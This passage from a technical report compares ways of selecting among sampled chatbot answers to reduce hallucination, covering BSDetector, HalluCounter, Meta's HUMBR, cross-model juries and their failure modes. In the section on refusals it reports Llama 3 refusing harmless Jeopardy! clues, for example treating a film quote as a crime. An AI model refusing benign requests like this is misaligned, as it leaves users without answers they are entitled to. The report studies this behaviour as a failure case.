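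The verdict also comes from the model that made the mistake, so it can repeat a misconception as easily as the original answers did. It doesn't penalise vagueness either, because an answer such as "in the late nineteenth century" can still be judged correct.

Used alone, the verdict varied greatly in quality. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, its AUROC was 0.831 on GSM8K and 0.839 on SVAMP, where the model could work through the arithmetic again. It was 0.655 on TriviaQA and 0.506 on CommonsenseQA, which is close to chance. With the older Text-Davinci-003, the AUROC on GSM8K was only 0.521. The full BSDetector score did better in every test, but Chen and Mueller did not test the system with only the verdict removed, so the verdict's contribution is unclear.

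The paper fixes the weights at 0.7 and 0.3 and reports no test of other values. Its explanation of the 0.7 contradicts its formula. According to the text, this weight should be larger the more one trusts the model's verdict on itself. In the formula, however, it multiplies consistency, so raising it makes the verdict count for less, and anyone adjusting the weights should follow the formula.

Later tests support giving verdicts a fairly low weight. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) compared several kinds of confidence score on question-answering tests. Scores based on agreement or token probabilities consistently beat those from language models judging the answers, though the ranking of individual scores changed considerably from one dataset to another.

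### Token probabilities and learned combinations

The chatbot's token probabilities also link the question to the answer. The chatbot calculates them as it generates the answer, so they need no extra computation, but many companies don't make them available. Multiplying them penalises long answers, so many systems use an average per token instead.

A 2025 method called CoCoA combines token probabilities with agreement between samples in fixed proportions, so it needs no labelled answers. It did not score best on any test in Chauhan and colleagues' comparison of detection methods.

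The usefulness of token probabilities depends heavily on the model. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the best token-probability score for GPT-4o had an AUROC of 0.842, almost the same as the 0.840 for the best score that used only the text of the answers. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 0.542 and 0.845. Fixed weights that suited GPT-4o would have added mostly noise with Gemini.

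Agreement between answers is a more dependable starting point. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, tested 21 methods on trivia, mathematics and programming problems with models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek families. How well each method worked depended on the task and on whether the model reasoned before answering, but the two with the best overall results both measure agreement among samples. This fits the larger weight that HalluCounter and BSDetector give to agreement, though it doesn't support the specific value of 0.7.

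Instead of fixing the weights, Bouchard and Chauhan tune them on answers that the user has graded. They convert every score to a scale from 0 to 1 and take a weighted average. Their free software, uqlm, does this for any combination of the scores. The tuned average usually detected hallucinations better than any of the individual scores in it.

Chauhan and colleagues compared this weighted average with three more flexible methods. Logistic regression also adds up weighted scores, but converts the total into a probability. Random forests and gradient-boosted trees use many decision trees, so the effect of one score can depend on another. For example, a tree could use the question score only when the answers disagree.

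The flexible methods need more data. The weighted average often stopped improving after 100 to 200 labelled answers, and logistic regression usually after 100 to 300. The tree methods needed 300 to 500. The extra flexibility helped on OpenR1-Math, a set of mathematics problems, where the random forest reached an AUROC of 0.90 with both Gemini models, while the weighted average levelled off between 0.80 and 0.86. Gradient-boosted trees sometimes got worse with more data when judging individual claims in long answers. Chauhan and colleagues recommend logistic regression as the best general compromise.

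### Fitting the weights to one's own questions

All of these learned combinations are designed to detect hallucinations, and some scores that help with detection are useless for choosing between answers to the same question. Semantic entropy, for example, describes a whole set of answers, so all ten candidates get the same value. If a learned combination relies mostly on semantic entropy, it will have a good AUROC but rank the candidates for each question almost at random.

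An organisation can use questions from its own users to fit the weights for choosing an answer. It needs perhaps a few hundred questions, each with the usual number of sampled answers, and someone has to mark every answer right or wrong. If they mark only the answers that the current system shows, they can't tell whether other weights would have picked better ones. A separate mark for answers that are true but too vague also helps, because without it the fitted weights may favour evasive answers.

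A language model can grade most of the answers if it has reference answers. Urlana and colleagues had people label 500 answers, then compared automatic methods with those labels. Qwen2.5 32B agreed with the human labels 89.4% of the time, and simple text matching agreed 69.4% of the time. An error rate of about one in ten can hide the difference between two similar weights, so people should check at least some of the grades.

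Fitting is easy with only two kinds of evidence. The program calculates and stores all the scores, then tries each question weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. For each weight, it counts how often the selector picks a right answer. All 21 weights use the same stored scores, so this requires no new answers or NLI comparisons. The weights should include 0 because the question score may not improve the selection.

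Only questions with both right and wrong candidates help in choosing the weight. Suppose that, out of 300 questions, the chatbot gets 120 right every time and 90 wrong every time. Changing the weight can affect the result on only the remaining 90. If the selector succeeds on 60% of those, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. Two weights tested on the same questions can be compared more precisely than that, but similar weights will still be hard to tell apart. When a range of weights performs about equally well, one from the middle is a safer choice than the single best value, which may have scored highest by chance.

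Trying every combination soon becomes impractical with more kinds of evidence. Nine values for each of four weights, as in the translation study, already make 6,561 combinations. Logistic regression can fit them all at once if it learns from pairs of answers to the same question, one right and one wrong. With question scores *q* and agreement scores *r*, the model for answers *a* and *b* is

P(a is the right one) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[w₁(q_a − q_b) + w₂(r_a − r_b)]))

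Fitting finds the weights w₁ and w₂ that make the observed right answers most probable. Because the formula uses differences, any score that is the same for both answers cancels out. This would include semantic entropy and anything the model had learned about how hard the question is.

The final test needs questions that were not used to fit the weights. All the answers to one question have to stay on the same side of that split, since near-copies on both sides would make the weights look better than they are. The test should also include the greedy answer and a selector that ignores the question, to check that the weighted selector improves on both.

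Fitted weights can carry over to similar questions. Chauhan and colleagues trained combinations on one dataset and tested them on another from the same field, such as two sets of mathematics problems. The transferred combination beat the best single score in 23 of 28 tests, and its AUROC was never more than 0.03 below that of a combination trained on the test's own dataset. They did not test transfer between fields or between chatbots. Because GPT-4o's and Gemini's token probabilities behaved so differently, changing chatbots is a good reason to fit the weights again.

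## Measured gains in accuracy, in tests and in use

A program that detects errors well can still pick a wrong answer, so a test of selection has to count how often the answer it picks is right. Many published comparisons do this but also change the prompt, the model or the amount of computation, which makes it hard to tell how much of the gain comes from selection.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test gives every selector the same candidate answers, because otherwise a higher score could come from better candidates rather than better selection. It also needs several reference points, shown here with invented scores.

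| Reference point | What it measures | Example accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly picked candidate | The average quality of the candidates | 58% |
| Greedy answer | What the user would see without the method | 60% |
| Majority vote | What a program achieves by counting matching answers | 66% |
| Selector being tested | | 68% |
| Oracle | The best possible choice from these candidates | 80% |

This selector beats the greedy answer by 8 points, but a majority vote already beats the greedy answer by 6. The oracle scores 22 points higher than a random pick. The selector closes 10 points of that gap (45%), and the vote closes 8 (36%). Free-text answers rarely match exactly, so the random pick has to serve as the main comparison there.

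People, or a method unrelated to the selector's scores, should label the answers right or wrong. In the early BlenderBot experiment, human judges found contradictions far more often than the detector that had chosen the replies.

The choice of baseline can create most of a reported gain. *A Self-Consistency-Based Reranking for Narrative Question Answering* (Mohamed and Hamdi, 2026) tested three small models on questions about stories, using embeddings to choose the most typical of five answers. In the headline result, Pegasus-Large rose from 72.50% to 87.07%. The lower score is for a single answer before fine-tuning (extra training on the task), while the higher one is for selection after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning alone had raised the score to 85.82%, so selection added 1.25 points.

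In Mohamed and Hamdi's tests, selection raised BERTScore by 0.46 to 3.28 points across the three models, before and after fine-tuning. BERTScore measures similarity to a reference answer rather than accuracy, and it can give a high score to an answer with the wrong year.

### HalluCounter's human evaluation

HalluCounter chooses answers by contradiction and entailment. Urlana and colleagues asked experts whether they agreed with its choices on 500 *Jeopardy!* clues and 500 Kaggle questions. The experts agreed in 82.4% of the *Jeopardy!* cases and 84% of the Kaggle cases. For answers from Llama 3 70B alone, the figures were 75.8% and 86%. These agreement rates do not show how often the chosen answers were right.

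The experts judged each choice together with HalluCounter's verdict on whether the chatbot was hallucinating. If the verdict is "hallucinated", the program picks the least contradicted of the answers it has labelled wrong. An expert can agree with that choice while knowing the answer is false. HalluCounter gave this verdict for 52% of the *Jeopardy!* clues and 66% of the Kaggle questions in the test sets that supplied the cases, so the share of right answers could be far below 82% or 84%.

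The evaluation also lacks a baseline without selection, although annotators had marked all 19,560 answers in the two test sets, ten for each of 1,956 questions. Anyone with those marks could calculate the accuracy of HalluCounter's choices, a random pick, a majority vote and the oracle.

Urlana and colleagues found that the most common cause of failure for Llama 3 70B on *Jeopardy!* was complete inconsistency among the ten answers, which affected 21.4% of 500 cases. When every answer is different, a selector that relies on agreement has little basis for choosing one.

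HalluCounter's confidence score measures how much its labels agree, not how accurate they are. For Llama 3 70B on *Jeopardy!*, average confidence was 100%, but balanced accuracy was 0.44 in the paper's comparison of sample sizes. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates for recognising right answers and for recognising wrong ones, and random guessing would score 0.5. The confidence and accuracy figures may come from different versions of the classifier.

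### BSDetector against the greedy answer

Chen and Mueller measured the accuracy of the answers that BSDetector chose. The program picked the answer with the highest trustworthiness score out of five. The score combines non-contradiction, exact matches and the chatbot's assessment of its own answer. The table shows the percentage accuracy for two OpenAI models from 2023 or earlier.

| Test set | Text-Davinci-003: greedy / selected | GPT-3.5 Turbo: greedy / selected |
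|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 12.5 / 16.8 | 47.5 / 69.4 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 65.7 / 70.0 | 75.3 / 82.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 71.5 / 72.8 | 72.7 / 73.2 |
| TriviaQA | 69.8 / 70.5 | 73.5 / 76.0 |

Accuracy rose in all eight tests, but the method took about ten times as much computation as generating a single answer. The 22-point rise on GSM8K stands out, but step-by-step prompting may explain much of it. Only the comparison samples were generated with instructions to explain each step, so the program was probably using more accurate answers to choose among less accurate ones.

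Simply displaying one of the step-by-step answers might have achieved much of the same gain with far less computation. Chen and Mueller tested neither this nor a majority vote among the step-by-step answers. Their experiment without the step-by-step prompt measured only how well the confidence score separated right answers from wrong ones, so it does not show how much of the accuracy gain came from the prompt.

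The result shows that at least one of GPT-3.5's five candidate answers was right on at least 69.4% of the GSM8K problems.

The gains of 0.7 and 2.5 points on TriviaQA are a better guide to factual questions, where working through steps helps less. Chen and Mueller checked the TriviaQA answers by hand because the dataset's reference answers do not cover every correct reply. This makes the labels more reliable, but without a comparison to a random pick or an oracle, it is unclear how much of the possible gain BSDetector achieved.

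### Ranking by entailment

In tests by Wan and colleagues, ranking sampled replies by entailment made small chatbots more faithful to a supplied text, but the simpler method of ranking them by probability usually did better. With GPT-2 small, top-*k* sampling and five candidates on FaithDial, entailment ranking raised the share of faithful replies by 6.5 percentage points and probability ranking by 12.2. Both gains are measured against a single random sample, which is equivalent to picking one of the candidates at random.

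The same pattern held across four models, three datasets and two methods of random sampling. Probability ranking won 23 of the 24 comparisons. With beam search, entailment ranking won seven of twelve comparisons and tied one.

The generation method sometimes mattered more than the ranking method. With T5-base, a model with 220 million parameters, beam search without ranking produced faithful replies 99.3% of the time on FaithDial. The best result from ranking random samples was 95.3%. All the chatbots had trained on FaithDial conversations, and the results were much worse elsewhere. On TopicalChat, no combination of model, generation method and ranking made more than 28% of replies faithful.

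Wan and colleagues used a classifier built on RoBERTa-large to label the replies as faithful or hallucinated. The NLI model that calculated the entailment scores was also built on RoBERTa-large, so the two models may have shared some mistakes. The results also measure only faithfulness, and a reply that repeats part of the supplied text can be faithful without answering the user.

Malon and Zhu repeated the comparison on news summaries written by larger models, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, using 175 articles from each of two datasets. They scored each summary against its article with two automatic measures. SummaC uses NLI, QAFactEval uses question answering, and higher scores are better on both.

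| Model and articles | SummaC: greedy / one sample / entailment ranking | QAFactEval: greedy / one sample / entailment ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, CNN/Daily Mail | 0.447 / 0.448 / 0.453 | 0.595 / 0.599 / 0.590 |
| Llama 2, XSum | 0.356 / 0.378 / 0.358 | 0.580 / 0.572 / 0.576 |
| Mistral, CNN/Daily Mail | 0.423 / 0.412 / 0.441 | 0.552 / 0.531 / 0.527 |
| Mistral, XSum | 0.413 / 0.387 / 0.394 | 0.575 / 0.538 / 0.536 |

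Entailment ranking beat the greedy summary in three of the four tests on the NLI-based measure, though two of those gains were tiny. It did worse in all four on the measure that does not use NLI. The differences are small, but they show why a test of an NLI selector needs labels from another source.

Malon and Zhu's own method, which chooses one sentence at a time by shared words, scored much higher than entailment ranking on SummaC, with 0.619 for Llama 2 on CNN/Daily Mail. On QAFactEval, ordinary beam search beat their method in three of the four tests. Human raters found no error in 74.7% of the sentences in Llama 2's CNN/Daily Mail summaries when it used their method, compared with 69.0% for beam search, but the two were almost equal on XSum, at 74.1% and 73.9%. Malon and Zhu did not collect human ratings for entailment ranking.

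### Choosing and rewriting long answers

Checking individual facts gives a clearer gain on long answers. Wang, Song and colleagues asked models for ten biographies of each of 183 people and chose the one whose facts had the most support from the other nine. They compared it with the average of all ten, which is the expected result of a random pick. A separate language model checked the facts against Wikipedia, so the accuracy scores did not depend on agreement among the samples.

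| Method | Llama 2 7B: correct facts | Llama 2 70B: correct facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 53.2% | 63.1% |
| Universal self-consistency | 53.5% | 61.6% |
| Best-supported biography | 58.2% | 66.5% |
| New biography from supported facts | 67.7% | 73.1% |

Choosing the best-supported biography raised the share of correct facts by 5.0 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger one. Universal self-consistency, in which the model reads all the candidates and picks the most consistent, did no better than chance with the smaller model and slightly worse than chance with the larger one.

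Writing a new biography from well-supported facts improved accuracy about three times as much as choosing an existing one. With Llama 2 7B, a random biography contained about nine correct facts and eight incorrect ones. The best-supported existing biography had about nine correct and seven incorrect, and the new one had about ten correct and five incorrect. The new biographies were shorter, but the rise in correct facts shows that length was not the only reason for the gain.

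Rewriting also worked with only two sampled biographies from Llama 2 70B. It reached 70.4% and achieved more than half of the gain seen with ten samples. These results suggest that choosing among long answers misses much of the possible benefit, because the best available answer still contains many errors.

### Meta's benchmark results

Meta's system, HUMBR, measures agreement between answers using embeddings and shared wording instead of NLI. Fang and colleagues tested it on TruthfulQA and on two parts of LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks. The model labels contract clauses in one part and recalls legal rules or applies them to facts in the other. Each question had eight candidate answers, four from Llama 3.3 70B and four from Gemini 2.0 Flash.

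| Method | TruthfulQA: true and informative | Contract clauses: accuracy | Legal rules: exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | 69.5% | 35.1% | 44.4% |
| Universal self-consistency | 76.5% | 39.2% | 49.3% |
| HUMBR | 80.3% | 54.2% | 53.5% |
| Oracle | 81.5% | 69.7% | 59.0% |

HUMBR closed 55% of the gap between the greedy answer and the oracle on contract clauses, and 62% on legal rules. For about 15 in every 100 contract-clause questions, the candidates included the right label but HUMBR still did not choose it.

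The TruthfulQA gain of nearly 11 points is striking because the questions target misconceptions that models might share. Claude Opus 4.5 marked the answers, and Fang and colleagues checked its judgements against human ones, so the labels are reasonably independent. The score counts only answers that are both true and informative, so some of the gain may come from avoiding true but evasive answers rather than from correcting false ones.

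HUMBR's lead over the greedy answer may come from good selection or from better candidates supplied by the second model. The results do not include a random pick from the same eight answers, which would help separate these effects. They also lack a plain majority vote, which would have been easy on contract clauses because every answer ends in a label. HUMBR's lead over universal self-consistency is less impressive because that method failed on biographies.

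### Use in legal drafting

Meta also uses HUMBR in its compliance work. The system reads new regulations and drafts interpretations that engineers can follow, and a legal expert reviews and edits each draft before approving it. HUMBR chooses among 16 candidates from four models and flags a passage as ambiguous if even the best candidate agrees too little with the others.

Fang and colleagues had two legal experts compare the drafts with interpretations that lawyers had written without AI suggestions. The experts did not know which was which. HUMBR's draft won 30 comparisons and lost 7, a win rate of 81%. With so few comparisons, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 66% to 90%. HUMBR also beat universal self-consistency by 17 to 2.

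Fang and colleagues counted only the comparisons on which both experts agreed after checking each other's judgements. This makes each result more trustworthy, but it may exaggerate the win rate by leaving out close cases.

The experts also sorted the drafts by their main fault. These are the results.

| Result | Human drafts | HUMBR drafts |
|---|---|---|
| No fault found | 28.0% | 44.5% |
| Missed key sections | 28.0% | 0.8% |
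| Contradicted the source | 4.7% | 2.5% |
| Uncited references | 12.4% | 25.2% |
| Too long | 8.8% | 11.8% |
| Added complexity | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| Other faults, including restating the source | 8.3% | 11.0% |

The difference in missing sections is partly due to the test's design. Lawyers normally define a term once per document, while HUMBR repeats the definition wherever it applies. The experts saw only excerpts, so a human draft could seem to lack a definition that appeared elsewhere. Among drafts not marked as missing a section, 44.9% of HUMBR's and 38.9% of the human ones had no faults, which reduces HUMBR's lead from 16.5 percentage points to 6.

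HUMBR's drafts contradicted the source about half as often as the lawyers' did, but had twice the rate of uncited references. Many of these were numbers that the models had calculated from the regulation but that it did not state. Such a number may be correct and still fail a strict test of faithfulness. Checking for agreement does little to filter out these numbers, because several models can make the same calculation.

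The comparison with the lawyers supports using HUMBR for first drafts, but doesn't show how much its selector contributes. A single strong model might also have beaten the lawyers on these excerpts, but the evaluation didn't test one. The comparison with universal self-consistency comes closer to isolating the selector's effect, but it used only 19 cases.

Preliminary figures suggest that drafting with HUMBR cuts the time for an interpretation from hours to minutes. That saving may come mostly from having any usable draft to review. The evidence also comes from specialists who check every answer against its source, so it may not apply to a public chatbot whose users see only the chosen answer.

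### Agreement between different models

Recent tests have compared sampling one model repeatedly with sampling several models. Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025), in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, drew answers from 15 open models with 6 billion to 141 billion parameters, on 11 tasks covering arithmetic, science, general knowledge and common misconceptions. For each question, they took a majority vote over a total of about 40 answers from a team of models. For comparison, they also drew the same number of answers from each member alone.

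Across 586 teams of strong, similarly capable models, a team's accuracy was on average 1.33% higher than its best member's and 3.70% higher than its median member's. These gains are relative, so if the best member's vote scored 75%, a typical team would score about 76%.

92% of the teams beat their best member, which is a demanding baseline because an organisation may not know in advance which model will do best on its questions. Replacing some of an expensive model's answers with answers from cheaper models can also reduce the cost. Till and colleagues chose the teams using separate tasks, so the test questions did not influence which models were combined. But every method in the comparison used majority voting, so the results show how much mixing models helps, not how much selection improves on a greedy answer.

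*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) compared methods of selecting from the same 12 candidate answers, which Qwen3-235B produced for each question. In cross-model selection, three other models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) each solved the question once without seeing the candidates. The program then chose the candidate whose final answer matched the most solutions. In self-scoring, Qwen rated its own candidates from 0 to 10. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

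| Test set (number of questions) | Self-scoring | Majority vote | Cross-model selection | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics (30) | 30.0 | 36.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics (30) | 33.3 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 43.3 |
| OlympiadBench, olympiad mathematics (674) | 62.2 | 65.4 | 72.6 | 79.1 |
| MATH-500, competition-style mathematics (500) | 93.2 | 95.2 | 96.6 | 98.6 |
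| GSM8K, school mathematics (1,319) | 95.9 | 96.7 | 97.2 | 97.9 |
| GPQA, graduate science (198) | 26.3 | 33.3 | 35.9 | 53.0 |
| MMLU-Pro, broad knowledge (1,000) | 43.9 | 43.8 | 46.2 | 48.9 |

This is close to a fair test. The methods choose from the same candidates, the labels come from known answers, and the comparison includes a majority vote and an oracle. But it lacks a greedy answer and a random pick, so it doesn't show what a user would gain over an ordinary reply.

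The largest gain, 20 points on AIME 2024, amounts to six of 30 problems. It is statistically significant, and it was the same size when DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied the candidate answers. The AIME 2025 result is less certain, because Liu reports it as 40.0% in the main comparison and 33.3% in a later one, a difference of two problems. The gain on OlympiadBench is smaller, at 7.2 points, but was measured on far more questions.

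Asking Qwen to score its own answers was worse than a majority vote on five of the seven test sets and practically no better on the other two. Other selectors that rely heavily on a model's judgement of itself may have the same problem, though a more elaborate prompt might have improved Qwen's results. Liu also compared cross-model selection with four models trained to judge reasoning, and none beat it on any of the four test sets used. The strongest, AceMath-72B, tied with cross-model selection on AIME 2024 but scored 30.3% on GPQA, below a majority vote.

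#### Different mistakes or stronger models

Cross-model selection uses knowledge from other models, some of which may be better than the one that wrote the candidates. On AIME 2024, a panel of Qwen and the three other models reached 70.0% when it answered directly by majority vote. Qwen's 12 candidates included a correct answer for only 56.7% of the problems, so the panel solved some that Qwen had missed in all 12 attempts. An organisation that can run such a panel may do better to show the panel's answer than to use the panel to choose from one model's answers.

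Removing panel members one at a time gives further evidence that their strength matters. The panel's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 70% to 50% without either Claude or Kimi, but rose to 77% when either Qwen or DeepSeek was removed.

To test whether mixing models helps when average accuracy is the same, Liu also compared mixed panels with panels made by resampling each of their members. The mixed panels were 12.5 to 16.7 points more accurate on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, they ranged from 0.8 points less accurate to 3.6 points more accurate. Differences in the models' mistakes therefore explain part of the benefit on AIME 2024, but that test has only 30 problems.

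Taking more samples from one model was a poor substitute for combining answers from different models. Accuracy from majority voting with Qwen levelled off at about eight samples on AIME 2024, and reached only 43.3% with 32. Repeated answers from the same model tended to be wrong on the same problems. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.68, compared with 0.52 for different models in the Qwen family and 0.47 for models from different families.

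Stronger judges did not help much either. Liu replaced the three other models with Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but kept Qwen's candidates. Accuracy stayed at 56.7% on AIME 2024, which was already the ceiling, and at 35.9% on GPQA, where the ceiling was 53.0%.

The GPQA and MMLU-Pro scores are low for large models of 2026. The models may have lost some points because of the required answer format or the automatic marking. When Liu examined six GPQA questions that the whole panel seemed to get wrong in the same way, two of the answers were right but worded differently. The gaps between selectors are probably more informative than the absolute scores.

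Liu reduced the number of answers needed from a panel of four models by asking two first and the other two only if the first two disagreed. On MATH-500, this matched the full panel's accuracy of 95.6% with an average of 2.2 answers per question. The average rose to 3.2 on AIME 2024, because the first two models disagreed on 60% of its problems.

### Which questions gain most

Selection helps most when a model can find the right answer but often misses it. On GSM8K, the benefit has shrunk as models have improved. In 2022, majority voting added almost 18 points to PaLM's accuracy. With Qwen3-235B, majority voting already scores 96.7%, and an oracle that picks a correct answer whenever one was sampled scores 97.9%, so no selector could add more than 1.2 points. On OlympiadBench, the gap between majority voting and the oracle is still nearly 14 points, and cross-model selection closed about half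 of it.

Selection by agreement can fail even when some candidates are right, because the wrong ones may also agree. On both AIME 2024 and GPQA, the gap between the vote and the oracle was about 20 points. Cross-model selection closed all of it on AIME 2024 but only 13% of it on GPQA. Separate mistakes on difficult mathematics problems seldom lead to the same answer because so many wrong results are possible. They coincide more often on multiple-choice questions, which offer few wrong answers.

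A model can also approach a math problem in several ways, but it usually can't work out a date it never learned. This may be why BSDetector gained so little on TriviaQA. The TruthfulQA result shows that larger gains are possible on some factual questions, at least when the candidate answers come from two models.

The method is less promising for programs, even though a computer can test whether two of them behave alike. On HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, Liu grouped four models' programs by their outputs and chose one from the largest group. The chosen programs were correct 90.9% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the best single model. An organisation that already knows which model is best for its questions may therefore gain nothing from adding weaker models' answers.

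## How the chosen answer can still be wrong

A selector that relies on agreement can show a false answer because the samples agree on it, because none of them is right, or because its scores are faulty. Urlana and colleagues checked HalluCounter's output on 500 questions from each of four test sets and sorted the failures into five types. The table gives the percentage of questions with each type of failure.

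| Cause, as the paper defines it | Llama 3 70B, *Jeopardy!* | Llama 3 70B, Kaggle | Several models, *Jeopardy!* | Several models, Kaggle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples completely inconsistent | 21.4 | 5.2 | 8.4 | 11.4 |
| More wrong samples than right ones | 0 | 6.2 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Fault in the NLI scores, classifier or choice | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Refusal: too little context, or ambiguous | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
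| Refusal: misleading, violent or contradictory question | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Total | 23.4 | 14.2 | 16.6 | 19.6 |

The totals probably understate how often the chosen answer was false. On three of the four sets, they are within about a point of the share of cases where experts disagreed with HalluCounter. The experts could agree with HalluCounter on a false answer if it had labelled that answer as hallucinated, so the analysis seems to leave such answers out.

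### No right candidate, or too few

The paper's example of complete inconsistency is a *Jeopardy!* clue about an old record that is still worth hearing, "an oldie but this". The correct answer is "goodie", but five of the ten samples were "Goldfinger", three were "gold", and the other two were "goldmine" and "Goldfish Crackers". HalluCounter labelled the model's response accurate and chose "Goldfinger".

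Half of those samples agree, so the first row of the table can't contain only questions whose answers all differed. It seems to cover questions for which no sample was right. If so, Llama 3 70B needed better candidates on *Jeopardy!*, and a better selector would have prevented very few of its failures, because 21.4 of the 23.4 points come from this row. An operator could have noticed the problem from the scattered answers, which shared little more than the word "gold", but not from HalluCounter's verdict.

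In the second type of failure, the right answer is present but outvoted. When asked which machine sends letters or photos over the telephone line, a model generated "modem" eight times and "fax machine" twice. HalluCounter chose "modem" and again labelled the response accurate. An oracle would have picked "fax machine", but a selector needs strong evidence beyond the vote count to overturn an eight-to-two majority. With BSDetector's weights, "modem" would have won even if the model had judged both answers correctly.

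Both minority samples gave the same machine, which is a warning sign because random errors would be more likely to differ. A repeated minority answer is a reason to check the question, but not to switch answers automatically, because the same mistake can also recur when the majority is right.

### A right answer with a wrong label

A model correctly answered "the core" in all ten samples when asked for the innermost layer of the sun. HalluCounter selected "The core" but labelled the response hallucinated. The user would therefore have seen the right answer with a false warning, or no answer if the program withheld everything with that label.

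Urlana and colleagues do not explain this mistake. Several of the samples were just "Core.", and NLI models often score single words poorly. Selectors also favor vague answers, and NLI models give long answers high scores. These scoring faults can change which answer the user sees.

An operator can look for questions where nearly all the samples match but the classifier rejects them. Some of these rejections will be false alarms, and others will be correct because the model repeats the same mistake every time. The operator can't tell which is which from the samples alone, so someone has to check the answers.

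### Refusals that agree with one another

The answer to the *Jeopardy!* clue "I didn't kill my wife!" was the film *The Fugitive*. All ten samples refused to respond, mostly because the model took the line as a statement about a crime. HalluCounter chose a refusal that mentioned "misleading or contradictory information". For a wordplay clue whose answer was "succinct", six samples said only "Okay", "Alright" or "Certainly", and the other four objected to the clue. HalluCounter chose "The answer is: Not applicable to the context."

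Neither choice displaced a right answer, because no sample contained one. Refusals do more harm when only some of the samples refuse. Suppose four of ten samples refuse in similar words, three give the right answer, and three give different wrong answers. Three other samples support each refusal, but only two support each right answer, so the most-entailment rule chooses a refusal.

Refusals are easy to recognise by stock phrases such as "I am unable to", so a program can exclude them before scoring the other answers. It should still record how many samples were refusals, because a high share may mean that the question is unclear or that the model lacks the knowledge to answer it.

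### Questions with two right answers

Urlana and colleagues warn that HalluCounter may misjudge the *Jeopardy!* clues that have more than one correct answer. The question "What is the capital of Georgia?" also has two correct answers, Tbilisi for the country and Atlanta for the US state. If the answer is Atlanta in seven samples and Tbilisi in three, a selector shows Atlanta, which doesn't help someone asking about the country. If the samples split evenly, a detector may report a hallucination although all ten answers are defensible.

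With an ambiguous question like "What is the capital of Georgia?", the answers fall into two stable groups, and a small addition to the question resolves the ambiguity. If the program adds "the country", nearly all the samples should change to Tbilisi. The program can also have the model state its interpretation in each answer. "The capital of the US state of Georgia is Atlanta" does not contradict a statement about the country, so the program could show both answers.

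### Errors that a model repeats every time

Errors that appear in every sample are the hardest to notice. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied these self-consistent errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They tested nine open Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on questions from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a set of science exam questions.

When a model's greedy answer to a question was wrong, the model generated 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. An NLI model compared all 16 and treated two answers as equivalent if each entailed the other. The error was classed as self-consistent if all 16 were equivalent and inconsistent otherwise.

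Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller models, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes. This limits selection, which can correct only errors that vary between samples.

The definition is strict, so the counts leave out many errors that would also defeat a selector. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, the chance that 15 samples all repeat it is 46%. Tan and colleagues would therefore count that error as inconsistent more than half the time, even though the wrong answer would win almost any vote. The fairly low temperature, however, raises the counts because it makes answers more likely to match.

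#### How four kinds of detector did

Tan and colleagues then tested whether existing detectors could find these errors. For each model and source of questions, they built two test sets with the same right answers and the same number of wrong ones. The wrong answers were all self-consistent in one set and all inconsistent in the other.

They compared four kinds of detector:

- **Token probability** averages the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens.
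- **P(True)** asks the model whether its own answer is true and uses the probability it gives to "true".
- **Semantic entropy** is the spread-of-meanings measure described earlier, here with ten sampled answers.
- **A probe** is a small neural network trained to recognise wrong answers from the model's internal state after the last token.

The table averages their AUROC scores over four models and both sources of questions.

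| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe, tested on the dataset it was trained on | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Probe, tested on the other dataset | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probes on two models, same dataset | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Probes on two models, other dataset | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Among the methods that needed no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting inconsistent errors and the worst at detecting self-consistent ones. When a model repeats the same mistake in every sample, the entropy is near zero, while its right answers sometimes vary a little. The errors can therefore look more certain than the right answers, which explains why the method's average on self-consistent errors was below chance.

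#### What a second model added

The last two rows of the table show the remedy that Tan and colleagues propose. A second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and another probe judges the second model's internal state. The program then takes a weighted average of the two probes' scores. This raised the average AUROC for self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86 on the same dataset and from 0.75 to 0.83 on the other.

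When the second model was large, its probe accounted for most of the improvement. On Qwen2.5 7B's answers to SciQ questions, that model's own probe scored 0.825 alone. A probe on Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.874 alone and 0.879 when the two were combined. With Qwen2.5 72B as the second model, the best weight for the 7B model's probe was zero. Even second models with 3 billion parameters helped, raising the score to 0.836 or 0.845, with the higher score coming from the model in a different family.

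The second model only has to process the answer once. Methods that sample answers from both models need 10 to 20 extra generations per question, according to Tan and colleagues. But a probe needs labelled answers for training and access to a model's internal states, which companies with closed models rarely provide.

A probe also can't help choose a correct answer when every candidate makes the same mistake. The program can only use the probe's output as a reason to withhold the answer or look for new ones.

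### Whether different models share their errors

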